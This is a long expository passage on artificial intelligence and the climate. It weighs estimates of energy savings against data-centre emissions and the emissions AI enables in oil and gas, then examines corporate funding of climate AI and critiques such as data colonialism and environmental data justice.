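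*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) used this framework to sort 523 environmental studies. Only 11 per cent considered systemic effects, while 58 per cent looked at particular applications. Overall, 82 per cent presented AI's effects as positive; 92 per cent of studies of applications did so, but only 53 per cent of studies of systemic effects. Engineers who study a smart grid usually built it to save energy, so their reports of savings aren't surprising. Counting studies also gives a study of a tool for one factory as much weight as a study of a change in world oil demand.

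The three levels can be turned into a sum:

net saving = claimed saving × (1 − share that would have happened anyway) × (1 − rebound) − footprint − enabled emissions

The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving lost because lower costs lead to more use. Enabled emissions come from activities that AI makes cheaper or larger, such as oil production.

Suppose a company says its AI system saves 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Its customers would have achieved half of this anyway by replacing old equipment, which leaves 500 tonnes. They spend some of the money they save on more heating, and this rebound effect cancels a fifth of the remaining saving, which leaves 400. Making and running the computers emits 50 tonnes, so the net saving is 350. If the same system also adds 350 tonnes by helping an oil company sell more oil, the net saving is zero.

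Nobody can directly measure what would have happened without AI, just as nobody can measure a forest project's baseline. Amazon, for example, says it has avoided over 3 million tonnes of packaging since 2015 with the help of an AI model that chooses the packaging for each item. It made other changes to its packaging over the same period, so the figure doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to the model.

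Rebound can cancel much more than a fifth of the expected savings. According to the IEA, smoother driving and better routes could cut a self-driving car's fuel use by over 20 per cent. If a car uses 20 per cent less fuel per kilometre but travels 10 per cent further, its total fuel use falls by only 12 per cent. If it travels 25 per cent further, it uses as much fuel as before.

### How AI saves energy

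Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment. Because they can't be sure how much the wind will blow, they keep other plants ready to fill a gap, and many of those burn gas. AI can improve wind forecasts, which lets operators keep fewer plants running and waste less wind power. It can also help existing power lines carry more electricity. A wire sags as it heats up, so operators limit the current, often using cautious assumptions about the weather. With sensors on the line and a model that predicts its temperature, they can safely send more. The IEA estimates that such methods could free as much as 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity, more than the growth it expects in data centres' load by 2030. The effect on emissions depends on whether the extra electricity comes from a source such as a wind farm or a coal plant.

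In a building, a control program learns how the temperature responds to the weather, the number of people inside and the equipment settings. It then looks for the settings that keep people comfortable with the least energy. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts the saving from better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning at around 10 per cent.

The best-known field result comes from Google, which used DeepMind's machine learning to control cooling in its data centres. The company reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. That would save about 3 per cent of total electricity at an efficient site and 12 per cent or more at an inefficient one, where cooling takes a larger share. Google measured the cut itself, in buildings with many sensors and engineers. In later trials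 with the building-equipment company Trane, DeepMind reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. These results are probably a better guide to what an ordinary office could achieve, and they agree with the IEA's figure.

Factories can use similar programs to adjust furnaces, motors and fuel. A better fuel mix can improve a cement plant's energy efficiency by more than 2 per cent. The IEA expects savings of 2 to 6 per cent in energy-intensive industries. For light industry, such as electronics and machinery, the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* projects savings of 8 per cent by 2035. Heavy industry may have less to gain because energy is a large share of its costs, so managers have already made the easy savings.

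### The large estimates and their assumptions

In its 2026 report, the IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3 per cent of the world's final energy use. This is roughly 3,600 terawatt-hours, more than seven times what data centres used in 2025, though the two amounts aren't equivalent because data centres use electricity and much of the saving would be fuel. The estimate assumes that companies overcome the barriers to using AI. Energy companies told the IEA that the largest barrier was a lack of digital skills.

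Other estimates are in tonnes of emissions. The IEA published one in 2025, and *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives another. Technology companies prefer to quote two older ones, by Google with the consultancy BCG and by Microsoft with the accounting firm PwC.

| Estimate | Potential saving per year | By | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Case studies scaled up to whole sectors |
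| Stern and colleagues | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes | 2035 | Assumed improvements in power, food and cars |
| Google and BCG | 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes (5–10% of emissions) | 2030 | BCG's experience with clients |
| Microsoft and PwC | 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes (1.5–4%) | 2030 | Model of the economy |

The IEA's estimate is the easiest to check. Its analysts took savings from real projects, such as the 10 per cent in buildings, and assumed that a plausible share of each sector would achieve them. This share was 50 to 70 per cent for road freight, depending on the country, and much lower for homes, because few have the necessary sensors. They left out any inventions that AI might produce. The total savings would be nearly five times data centres' emissions in the agency's central case for 2035, or about 4 per cent of energy-sector emissions, though the report's summary gives 5 per cent.

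The IEA says this is not a forecast. It calls the combined effect of these uses today marginal and sees no momentum towards widespread adoption. For the savings to equal data centres' emissions, about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15 per cent of other light industry would have to adopt the existing tools.

Stern and colleagues' estimate is up to four times as large, and depends much more on assumptions. They rated low-carbon products on a five-point scale for how affordable, attractive and accessible they are, and converted the ratings into market shares using the histories of similar technologies. They assumed that AI would improve some of the ratings. In the most optimistic case, AI helps to find meat and dairy substitutes that taste better than the originals and cost no more. The substitutes' market share in 2035 rises to between 27 and 50 per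 cent, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. The increase accounts for up to 3 billion of the 5.4 billion tonnes.

Another 1.8 billion tonnes come from electricity, where the paper assumes that AI raises the output of existing wind and solar capacity by up to 20 per cent. That seems very optimistic. Better grid management can only recover power that a wind farm could have produced but had to hold back. If farms hold back 5 per cent of their potential output, perfect management would raise output by about 5 per cent. AI can also predict breakdowns and adjust the angle of turbines, but the available wind still limits how much they produce. DeepMind's often-quoted 20 per cent improvement was in the economic value of wind power, not the amount generated.

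Stern and colleagues compare the savings with a high estimate of data centres' emissions, 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, and acknowledge that they left out rebound effects and AI's effects on polluting industries. They also note that they covered only three sectors, so the potential savings could be larger.

Critics object to the Google and Microsoft estimates because companies that sell AI produced them, without peer review or full details of their methods. Google's 5 to 10 per cent goes back to a 2021 article in which BCG cited its experience with clients. Applying those percentages to the world's emissions of about 53 billion tonnes gives the estimated tonnages. But a company that hires consultants to cut its emissions probably finds more to cut than most, and a large part of the world's emissions comes from homes, farms and small firms that don't hire consultants like BCG.

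All four estimates are of potential savings, not measured ones. New inventions could eventually add to these savings, but probably not by 2035, because energy technologies have taken over 30 years on average to get from invention to first sale, and another 20 to reach a mass market. DeepMind's list of over 2 million theoretical crystal structures, which Stern and colleagues mention as a possible source of better batteries, speeds up only the first part of that process.

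### How well companies support their claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) checked the evidence cited for prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Only 26 per cent of the claims cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. Many of the others relied on weaker sources such as company websites. Joshi also found that most of the claims concerned older, narrower kinds of AI, which use far less energy than chatbots and image generators. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot or similar system had substantially and verifiably cut emissions. He considers this a bait-and-switch in which companies use the benefits of one technology to justify the growth of another.

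Joshi is a clean-energy advocate, and the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels published his report, but his point about types of AI is consistent with Galaz and colleagues' finding that most climate AI research uses older methods. A company could therefore keep most of the current benefits while building far fewer data centres.

Joshi goes further and says that the growth in generative AI's energy use far outweighs any benefits from older AI. That claim is harder to support. The IEA's potential savings, if achieved, would be several times larger than data centres' emissions. Nobody has added up the savings achieved so far, so neither side can show whether savings or emissions are larger today.

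### Oil, gas and enabled emissions

Oil companies were using powerful computers long before the AI boom. In 2024 they owned 24 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, up from 11 in 2000. To find oil, they send sound waves into the ground and turn the echoes into a picture of the rock. According to BCG, processing a three-dimensional survey used to take a year, and AI can cut this to about two weeks. Companies also use AI to choose where to drill, to predict when pumps will fail and to get more oil out of old fields. Some uses reduce emissions, for example by detecting methane leaks sooner.

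*AI's climate problem is worse than we thought* (Atkin, 2026) describes a partnership, announced in 2019, that Microsoft and ExxonMobil said could raise Exxon's production by as much as 50,000 barrels a day. Burning a barrel of oil releases roughly 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning the extra oil would release about 8 million tonnes a year. That equals the annual emissions of 23 data centres like the hypothetical one with 100 megawatts of computing load, on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because extra oil lowers the price and some other producers pump less. If they cut production by half as much as Exxon raised it, the net increase would be about 4 million tonnes a year.

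The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could help the oil industry extract another 470 billion barrels from existing fields. Burning all of that oil would release about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than five years of the world's energy-related emissions. This would take decades and happen only if people still wanted to buy the oil.

Researchers have paid little attention to such effects. Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra observe in *Counting own goals* (2026) that work on the digital industry has mainly assessed its own footprint and, less often, the emissions it helps to avoid. The first widely reported global estimate of enabled emissions appeared in *npj Climate Action* in August 2026. Will and Holly Alpine, who had left Microsoft in 2024 to start a campaign on the subject, produced the estimate with independent researcher Nathan Geldner and Purdue University economist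 Maksym Chepeliev.

Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) describes a study that collected evidence of how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and renewable energy, then put these gains into a model of the world economy. In such a model, cheaper production lowers prices, buyers use more, and the effects spread to other industries. The study covered 64 scenarios with different levels of AI use. When AI improved productivity in both kinds of energy, emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes a year, equal to 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not raise productivity in fossil fuels. To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as oil and gas.

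This result arises largely because the fossil fuel industry is bigger than the renewables industry. Suppose fossil fuels supply 80 units of energy and renewables 16, and AI makes both cheap enough to raise sales of each by 1 per cent. Fossil fuels then grow by 0.8 units and renewables by only 0.16. Holly Alpine told the Sierra Club that AI, left to the market, therefore strengthens the existing fossil fuel system.

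Atkin reports that enabled emissions would be 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres. If data centres emit the roughly 175 million tonnes implied by the IEA's April 2026 projection, the range would be about 2.7 to 10 times. TechRepublic's *Could AI Increase Fossil Fuel Emissions in APAC Oil and Gas?* (2026) notes that these effects are modelled, and nobody has measured them. The model also leaves out possible breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion or long-lasting energy storage. Michael Lazarus, a climate researcher who advised the team, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone would model those.

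An IEA calculation suggests that the study's results may be too high. The agency estimated that if oil became 10 dollars a barrel cheaper, people would burn enough extra fuel to add the emissions of 20 million cars. At an assumed 4 tonnes per car, that is 80 million tonnes a year, about a sixth of the study's lowest result of 470 million tonnes. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, since the study also includes gas and allows the whole economy to adjust. Even so, for emissions to rise by 470 million tonnes or more, AI must make fossil fuels much cheaper or buyers must respond very strongly to lower prices.

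Much of the evidence for AI's benefits to oil companies also comes from consultancies that advise those companies. Anyone who distrusts BCG's claim that AI can cut emissions by 5 to 10 per cent has as much reason to be careful with its claim about two-week surveys.

### Replies from the IEA and the companies

Changemakr's *Dangerous consequences*, an article on AI's climate framing, says the IEA and AI's supporters make a "convenient case" that green uses can more than offset AI's emissions, and that this hides AI's role in the oil fields. The IEA's 2025 report is more careful than this suggests, listing cheaper oil and gas among the possible rebound effects and warning that such effects could cancel the savings. But the IEA didn't estimate their upper limit, so the figure of 1.4 billion tonnes doesn't include them. The agency concluded that both the fear that AI will accelerate climate change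 and the hope that AI alone will solve it seemed overstated.

Microsoft told Inside Climate News that technology is critical to helping industries decarbonise and that progress has to be balanced with today's energy needs. It also said it had matched all its electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, but that concerns the company's own footprint, not the oil its customers produce. The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, told Axios that its members were producing more energy while reducing emissions. This may well be true of emissions from wells and pipelines, but most of oil's emissions come from burning it.

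Technology companies have set different limits on their work for oil and gas producers. Google said in 2020 that it would stop building AI tools for oil extraction, and Microsoft set out rules for its work with energy companies in 2022. The journalist David Roberts (2026), in *At least for now, AI is making climate change worse*, asked Holly Alpine and Chepeliev whether other suppliers would step in if Microsoft withdrew. If they would, much of the extra oil would have been produced anyway, and Microsoft's enabled emissions should be discounted in the same way as a claimed saving. The discount would not reduce the industry's total, however. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, has signed a deal with OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 to use AI agents, so chatbot makers are entering this market too.

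Brian Janous, a former colleague of Holly Alpine who now develops data centres, told Axios that clean technology would win anyway and that he would rather focus on using AI to help it.

### AI that looks for ore

Mining companies use AI in much the same way as oil companies. Miners train a model on rock samples, magnetic surveys and old drilling records from places where ore has been found, then use it to score other places by how similar they are. KoBold Metals, an American company, uses such methods at the Mingomba copper deposit in Zambia. Geologists already knew about the deposit, so the models mainly help the company decide where to drill next.

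The effect on emissions is less obvious for copper than for oil, because copper isn't burned. Suppose an electric car needs 60 kilograms more copper than a petrol car, and producing a tonne of copper emits 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The extra copper would add about a quarter of a tonne of emissions, which the car could offset within a few months if it charges from a fairly clean grid. Copper used in a data centre might not save any emissions. The enabled-emissions study is about energy and has no figure for metals. A carbon total would also leave out local damage like that at Ok Tedi.

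### Adding up the world's savings and emissions

The IEA estimates that AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035, and it now expects data centres to emit 350 million tonnes that year, which leaves a net saving of 1.05 billion. Including enabled emissions would reduce that saving to about 580 million tonnes on the lowest estimate, while on the highest AI would add 750 million. If companies achieved only half of the potential saving, AI would add about 120 million tonnes even on the lowest estimate. The figures come from different models and aren't fully compatible, but they show that enabled emissions could decide whether AI helps or harms the climate, and that they matter more than data centres' own emissions.

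AI could also offset the savings by speeding up economic growth. The IEA's 2026 report estimates that this extra growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. At the upper end, this would more than cancel the 3 per cent saving in final energy use. Most of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use. The effect on emissions would depend on which fuels supplied the extra energy. The agency expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

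## Who funds and controls climate AI

Technology companies promote the benefits of climate AI and supply much of what it needs. A research team that wants to map floods or traffic fumes needs data, computing, money and skilled staff, and few teams have all four. The organisations that provide what a team lacks can influence which problems it studies and whether the work continues after the grant ends.

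### What each partner supplies

Companies practice data philanthropy when they lend or give their data for public purposes. The World Economic Forum and UN Global Pulse, a data unit the United Nations set up in 2009, began promoting it around 2011. The French phone company Orange ran an early trial in 2012.

A phone company knows which mast each phone connects to, so its records can show where people go after a flood. Before sharing such records, a company normally removes names, but that isn't enough to protect people. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times could single out 95 per cent of people in the records of 1.5 million phone users. Companies therefore often share only totals, such as the number of phones that moved between two districts. Totals are much safer to share, but they hide details that researchers may need.

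The table shows who contributed to Global Pulse's 2017 Data for Climate Action challenge, based on the launch announcement (UN Global Pulse, 2017). The last column is partly an inference from each partner's business.

| Contribution | Supplier | What the supplier could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nine companies at first | Publicity and new uses for the data |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft | Researchers who know its cloud |
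| Software for charts | Tableau | Researchers who know its software |
| Sponsorship | Western Digital, Skoll Global Threats Fund | For Western Digital, publicity for data storage; for the fund, progress on its charitable aims |
| Organisation | UN Global Pulse | A demonstration of data philanthropy |
| Research | 97 teams | Data, recognition and results to publish |

The researchers contributed about 32 person-years of work, assuming each team had two people working half-time for the four months they had.

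### The challenges of 2014 and 2017

Global Pulse held its first contest, then called the Big Data Climate Challenge, before a UN climate summit in September 2014. *Invitation to submit to the UN Big Data Climate Challenge* (Townsend, 2014) asked for recently implemented or published projects and offered the winners a trip to New York to present them. Entries came from 40 countries. UN Global Pulse's *UN Big Data Climate Challenge winners* (2014) names two winners. One was Global Forest Watch, which combines satellite images with public reports to monitor forests. The other came from the International Center for Tropical Agriculture, which used harvest records and seasonal forecasts to advise Colombian rice farmers on matters such as when to plant. Both projects already existed, so the contest mainly gave them publicity.

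The 2017 challenge gave researchers data they couldn't otherwise get. Robert Kirkpatrick, then Global Pulse's director, argued that climate action requires information about human behaviour and that companies hold most of it. The contributors included the satellite operator Planet, Google's navigation app Waze, Orange and the Spanish bank BBVA's data company. Eleven companies eventually took part, according to UNDP's *Data philanthropy will drive climate resilient development*.

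More than 450 teams from 67 countries applied, and 97 received access to company data. Global Pulse announced the winners that November at the UN climate conference in Bonn. The grand prize went to researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and Mexico's national institute of ecology and climate change. They fed Waze's traffic data for Mexico City into a model of vehicle emissions to compare how transport policies, including a switch to electric vehicles, would affect air pollution and greenhouse gases.

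A team from the Georgia Institute of Technology won an award for using Orange's data from Senegal to plan road repairs. Another winning team combined BBVA's card transactions with weather data to study how air pollution affects spending in Spain. According to Data-Driven Lab, that team concluded that cities had an economic reason to do more about pollution.

The Mexico City project led to further work. Reset Lab's *Electrifying the urban transportation sector by building on equitable foundations* describes an index that the researchers and the Mexican institute then designed to show where electric buses should come first. The US Environmental Protection Agency sponsored a study of how much energy the city's buses use. This is a good result for a contest, but Reset Lab doesn't report that the city changed its policies or that emissions fell.

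### Espinoza and Aronczyk on the companies' motives

Espinoza and Aronczyk (2021) studied the two challenges for *Big Data for Climate Action or Climate Action for Big Data?*, published in *Big Data & Society*. They contacted 38 experts and interviewed 19, including senior staff at the UN and at data companies. They also read reports and publicity, and attended three "data for good" events run by Bloomberg, the World Economic Forum and a Canadian bank. They concluded that the campaign used climate change to make companies' collection of personal data seem legitimate while governments were tightening privacy laws.

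Their best evidence comes from the organisers. A Global Pulse director recalled a mobile operator that worried about its image because it charged people for calls and then sold their data. The operator was interested in data philanthropy "as a way to offset that". A member of the 2017 evaluation committee, who worked at the World Economic Forum, said that work on farming or water rights means telling particular people to behave differently. Climate data let companies describe changes in the Earth instead, "smudging away the social tensions". The Forum's 2011 report on personal data had listed people organising non-commercial uses of their data among the risks to be managed.

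*Who benefits from data for good* (2021), a shorter version of the argument, acknowledges that such projects may have some public benefits but raises the concern that they favour questions to which the answer is always more data collection.

The interviews are good evidence of how organisers persuaded companies to take part, but weaker evidence for the article's claim about the campaign's "ultimate goal", because the partners had different goals. A former UN climate adviser told the researchers that the UN wanted to involve new people to overcome the apathy that followed the failed 2009 Copenhagen conference. That is a climate motive, and the adviser may well have meant it. The researchers also found some interviewees through recommendations from others, which tends to produce a group with similar views.

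The argument about personal data also applies to some contributors more than others. Of the nine companies in the launch announcement, four offered data on weather, air pollution or the Earth's surface, which reveal little about individuals. Espinoza and Aronczyk say companies also supplied data for the 2014 contest, but the organizers asked for finished projects and didn't mention company data in their invitation.

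All 19 interviewees promoted cooperation between companies and public bodies. The researchers did not measure what the winning projects achieved or whether the campaign made people more willing to give up their data. The second question would require a study of Waze drivers or BBVA customers. A company that shares data to improve its image can still help a city cut pollution.

### Safir and Sharma's map of the field

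Espinoza and Aronczyk studied one campaign, whereas Safir and Sharma (2025) looked at the whole field in *Networks, narratives and neocoloniality of AI for Climate Action*. To find out who is doing this work, they used issue mapping, which traces the connections between organisations active on a subject. To find out how those organisations justify the work, they used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of texts supports particular interests.

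The map showed technology companies from the global North leading the field, with help from international non-profits and civil society groups. The texts relied on phrases such as "leveraging AI", "AI innovation" and "responsible AI". Talking about "leveraging AI" takes for granted that AI is the right tool and leaves only the question of how to use it. Safir and Sharma argue that this language hides the companies' pursuit of profit, and that the arrangement is neocolonial because people in the global South have little control over how others use AI on their climate problems.

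Maps of this kind tend to overrepresent organisations that publicise their work. A national weather service may hardly appear even if millions of people use its forecasts. Such maps also can't show who made the decisions within a particular project.

Safir and Sharma say that high entry costs keep countries in the global South from building their own systems. At an assumed price of 2 dollars per chip-hour, renting one server with eight AI chips costs about 140,000 dollars a year. Google can easily afford that, but many small weather services probably can't, which makes an offer of free computing hard to refuse.

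### Microsoft's AI for Earth

In July 2017, Microsoft's *Announcing AI for Earth* promised 2 million dollars for the first year, including training and free time on Azure, the company's cloud service. That December, Microsoft promised 50 million dollars over five years. The company was open about its commercial interest from the start. Its *AI for Earth can be a game-changer for our planet* (2017) sets out a plan to give small grants to new projects, then invest more in the most promising ones, help them sell their services, and build some of the advances into Microsoft's own products.

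The programme eventually made more than 850 grants to organisations in 110 countries, according to Microsoft. The charity African Parks used Microsoft's cloud to track elephants and direct rangers to threats. The Brazilian research institute Imazon used it to predict fires and deforestation in the Amazon. In Uganda, Ketty Adoch received a grant to detect changes to the land around Murchison Falls National Park, where companies were preparing to produce oil.

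Cloud credits cost the giver less than they are worth to the recipient. A later Microsoft programme with the Group on Earth Observations, an intergovernmental partnership, offered each project up to 60,000 dollars in cash and up to 60,000 in Azure credits. If Microsoft spends 30 cents to provide computing that it sells for a dollar, the maximum credit award costs it 18,000 dollars. Recipients could use the credits for three years. After that, a project that needs 20,000 dollars of computing a year would have to pay for it or rebuild its system elsewhere.

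Grantees also depended on services that Microsoft could withdraw. The company had expanded AI for Earth to include the Planetary Computer, an online library of environmental data. Its Hub gave researchers free tools and computing power to analyse the data. Microsoft closed the Hub on 6 June 2024 because of stricter security requirements, according to ITC's *Big Geodata Newsletter*. The data stayed online, but users with active projects had to find another way to analyse them, as Esri, a mapping company that sells an alternative, pointed out.

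In May 2025 Microsoft introduced Planetary Computer Pro, an Azure service for organisations to manage their own maps and satellite images. *Introducing Microsoft Planetary Computer Pro* (NoraZhan, 2025) lists methane detection, insurance pricing and military surveillance among its suggested uses. Early customers include Space Intelligence, which supplies forest-carbon data. This is close to the last stage of the 2017 plan.

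Microsoft has apparently never announced an end to AI for Earth, but its more recent environmental grants come from its AI for Good Lab. Microsoft's *Investing in Washington state changemakers* (2025) describes a round worth $5 million over two years for 20 projects in Washington, the company's home state, not all of them environmental. Recipients get Azure credits and help from the lab's scientists.

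Critics call Microsoft's AI for Earth programme greenwashing. Researchers writing in The Conversation cite the company's cloud contracts with oil companies, its data centres' use of fossil power, and a forest that burned after Microsoft had paid to protect it as a carbon offset. They make a similar charge against Amazon, and Joshi extends it to the whole industry.

The programme was cheap for the publicity it brought, at ten million dollars a year, or about 0.01 per cent of Microsoft's 2018 revenue. Some of the publicity was also misleading. The December 2017 announcement described three buildings in Singapore that had cut energy costs by 15 per cent. Microsoft combined this figure with buildings' 40 per cent share of American energy use and suggested that such savings worldwide would cut global energy consumption by 6 per cent. Three buildings are too few to support a global estimate, and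 the American share doesn't apply to other countries. But the charge of greenwashing concerns Microsoft's use of the programme, which still gave African Parks a system for protecting elephants.

### Funders and UN programmes in 2026

Other cloud companies make similar offers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs the Compute for Climate Fellowship with IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under the auspices of UNESCO. In 2026 up to ten start-ups could share up to 2 million dollars in AWS credits, according to AWS. Google's philanthropic arm offered 30 million dollars for AI projects in health and climate resilience. GEO AquaWatch's *Google.org Impact Challenge* (2026) reports that recipients may also get cloud credits and six months of free help from Google's experts. In 2024 the Bezos Earth Fund, a philanthropy created by Amazon's founder, promised up to 100 million dollars for AI projects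 on climate and nature.

The UN climate body, the UNFCCC, has moved from promoting other organisations' projects to running its own. Its *Data for Climate Invites Researchers to Catalyze Data-Driven Climate Solutions* (2017) advertised Global Pulse's challenge. In 2023 its Technology Mechanism, which helps developing countries obtain climate technology, began an initiative on AI for climate action. The initiative concentrates on the poorest countries and small island states, and includes training, policy advice and a competition for AI projects.

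The UN's environment and development programmes help lead the Coalition for Digital Environmental Sustainability, which brings together governments, companies and charities. Governments also discussed AI and the environment at an AI summit in India in February 2026. An expert group chaired by the head of CEEW, an Indian research institute, advised the summit on using AI for climate action and on reducing the resources AI uses. These initiatives mostly provide advice and coordination, so a team that needs computing power will often still have to ask a company for it.

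### The case for company data, and public alternatives

Supporters of these partnerships argue that companies have data and computing that public bodies lack. IDB Invest's *Here's one example of how big data helps transportation in our region* describes how the Inter-American Development Bank Group uses Waze's live traffic data to assess the transport projects it finances in Latin America and the Caribbean. Surveys and roadside sensors could provide some of this information, but covering a whole region with them would be slow and expensive. Kirkpatrick has argued that failing to use such data probably does at least as much harm as leaks and privacy breaches. This comparison is impossible to verify, but failing to use the data does cause harm.

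Waze's exchange with cities also seems fairly balanced. In *Connecting Cities and Citizens to Improve Urban Mobility*, Fried explains that cities tell Waze about road closures and construction, and receive anonymous reports of accidents and slow traffic in return. Neither side pays, but Waze decides what it shares and could end the exchange. Its data also come from drivers with smartphones, so a city that relied only on this data could easily neglect people who walk or take the bus.

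For much climate work, the most important data are already public. The American Landsat and European Sentinel satellites provide free images of the whole planet, and the Planetary Computer's library includes much of their data. ECMWF publishes weather forecasts, and the European Union is building Destination Earth, a detailed simulation of the planet that runs on public supercomputers. Computing is harder to replace, because researchers have to compete for time on those machines and many countries have none.

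The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also lets public bodies demand company data they need to respond to an emergency such as a flood. The law wouldn't give a city a permanent supply of traffic data, so the city would still have to buy the data, collect its own or negotiate with a company like Waze.

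## The case that climate AI is extractive, and the replies

Nost and Colven argue that climate AI takes from people and places, which is different from making them dependent on a company. A city that relies on one company for its traffic data is in a weak position, but it hasn't necessarily lost anything to that company. Nost and Colven's article appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and was about climate projects in particular. Later critics have made similar arguments about the whole AI industry.

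### Nost and Colven's argument

Political ecologists have long complained that technical solutions to environmental problems leave out social relations and power. A flood model, for example, can predict which streets will flood but can't show why the poorest families live on them. Nost and Colven argue that climate AI repeats this mistake, and propose that researchers study its connections to computing, disasters and investment.

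Computing depends on the natural resources of particular places. A drought forecast for one country may run on water-cooled servers in another, so a project that protects people in one place can use up resources elsewhere.

In this argument, disasters are "shocks" that the AI industry profits from. The word recalls Naomi Klein's 2007 book *The Shock Doctrine*, which argued that governments and companies use crises to push through changes that people would normally resist. After a bad flood, a frightened government might buy a forecasting system without comparing prices, or give a company phone records that it had previously refused to release.

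Climate AI also changes landscapes by directing investment. A flood map can lower the price of houses in a neighbourhood, and an estimate of a forest's carbon can affect whether its owner keeps the trees or sells to a rancher.

Nost and Colven conclude that data-driven climate projects reproduce injustices that marginalised communities already face. They emphasise racial inequality and rich countries' continuing control over poorer ones. In two case studies, they map the philanthropies, charities, consultancies and technology companies that invest in climate AI, and find that many were interested in surveillance, greenwashing or "commodifying algorithms" (turning methods into products to sell). Two case studies can show that such motives exist, but not how common they are across the field.

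The point about investment has the best support. Flood scores have changed insurance premiums, and inflated baselines have brought forest projects millions of unearned carbon credits. But in both cases, much of the effect came from institutions' rules for using the predictions.

The point about shocks has much less support. A company that sells flood forecasts will probably sell more after a flood, as will a company that sells pumps, so higher sales alone don't show exploitation. A researcher would have to find that an AI company got terms it couldn't have got before the disaster. Machen and Pearce (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, warn that declaring a "climate emergency" can push governments towards authoritarian responses, but this is a prediction and they don't report a case of it. Emergencies can also work against companies, since the EU's Data Act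 lets public bodies demand company data during a flood.

Nost doesn't reject the technology. His University of Guelph profile page, *Eric Nost*, says he wants to experiment with data systems "towards more just and equitable ends". In ObserverXtra's *Guelph professor talks about the use of AI in conservation* (2026), he recalls that 15 years ago he would have needed an expert, special software and perhaps purchased data to find out how land cover had changed in his watershed.

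### Data colonialism

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the best-known theory of data as something companies take. In *Data Colonialism* (2019), they rejected the popular comparison between data and oil. Oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, but a record of someone's journey to work exists only because a phone tracked the journey and a company stored the result. Companies therefore have to take data from people's lives. Couldry and Mejias call the arrangements that turn daily life into a steady stream of data "data relations."

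Couldry and Mejias see data extraction as a new stage of colonialism, in which companies treat human life as free for the taking, much as colonial powers treated land and labour. They compare the terms of service that internet users accept without reading to the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read aloud in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) accepts that the "modes, intensities, scales and contexts" of dispossession have changed, but says that the drive to acquire resources for profit has not. *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities* (Couldry and Mejias, 2024) argues that a data grab has replaced the land grab.

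Couldry and Mejias identify four ways of speaking that make this taking look natural. People describe data as the "exhaust" of life, as if it belonged to nobody. They call the effort of producing data "just sharing", as if that effort had no value. They say that only large companies can process so much data. They also present society as a whole as the beneficiary, much as colonial powers claimed to bring civilisation.

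Supporters of climate AI often use the last two. UN Global Pulse, for instance, justified its Data for Climate Action challenge by saying that companies held most of the information that climate action needs. But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, and society does benefit from flood warnings.

The theory fits some kinds of climate data much better than others. Couldry and Mejias write mainly about social data, which includes phone and traffic records. A satellite that measures rainfall over Niger doesn't record anyone's daily life, and public agencies pay for most such satellites.

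Another difficulty is that the theory covers nearly everyone with a phone. If a banker in London and a herder in Kenya are both subjects of data colonialism, the term no longer separates the colonised from the colonisers. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that data collection and resistance to it don't develop in the global South exactly as they do in the North, because politics and economies differ so much. Couldry and Mejias reply to a similar concern in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), where they value the comparison with colonialism because it reveals centuries of continuity between colonialism and capitalism.

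### Environmental data justice

Environmental data justice applies these concerns to information about pollution, land and climate. The idea took shape at a 2017 meeting organised by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research network that Nost belongs to. EDGI's *Towards an Environmental Data Justice Statement* says that people make political choices when they create, distribute and give access to data, so data are not neutral. Researchers who follow this approach ask who decided what to measure, who can use the result and who is missing from the data.

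In 2019 Lourdes Vera and other EDGI members published an article on the "extractive logic" of environmental data, which includes practices such as separating data from the people and places they came from and manufacturing doubt about the data. Their main example was a rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed in the name of transparent science. The rule would have restricted the use of studies whose underlying data weren't public. Many studies of air pollution and health rely on confidential medical records, so requiring openness could have weakened protection from pollution. Environmental data justice therefore involves more than making all data public.

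Missing data can also cause harm. State of the Planet, a Columbia University publication, notes that a flood simulation without the topography of slums could underestimate the danger there, and that a wildfire model could overlook firebreaks that depend on traditional land management. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact*, climate modellers Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) examine how AI climate information affects global inequality.

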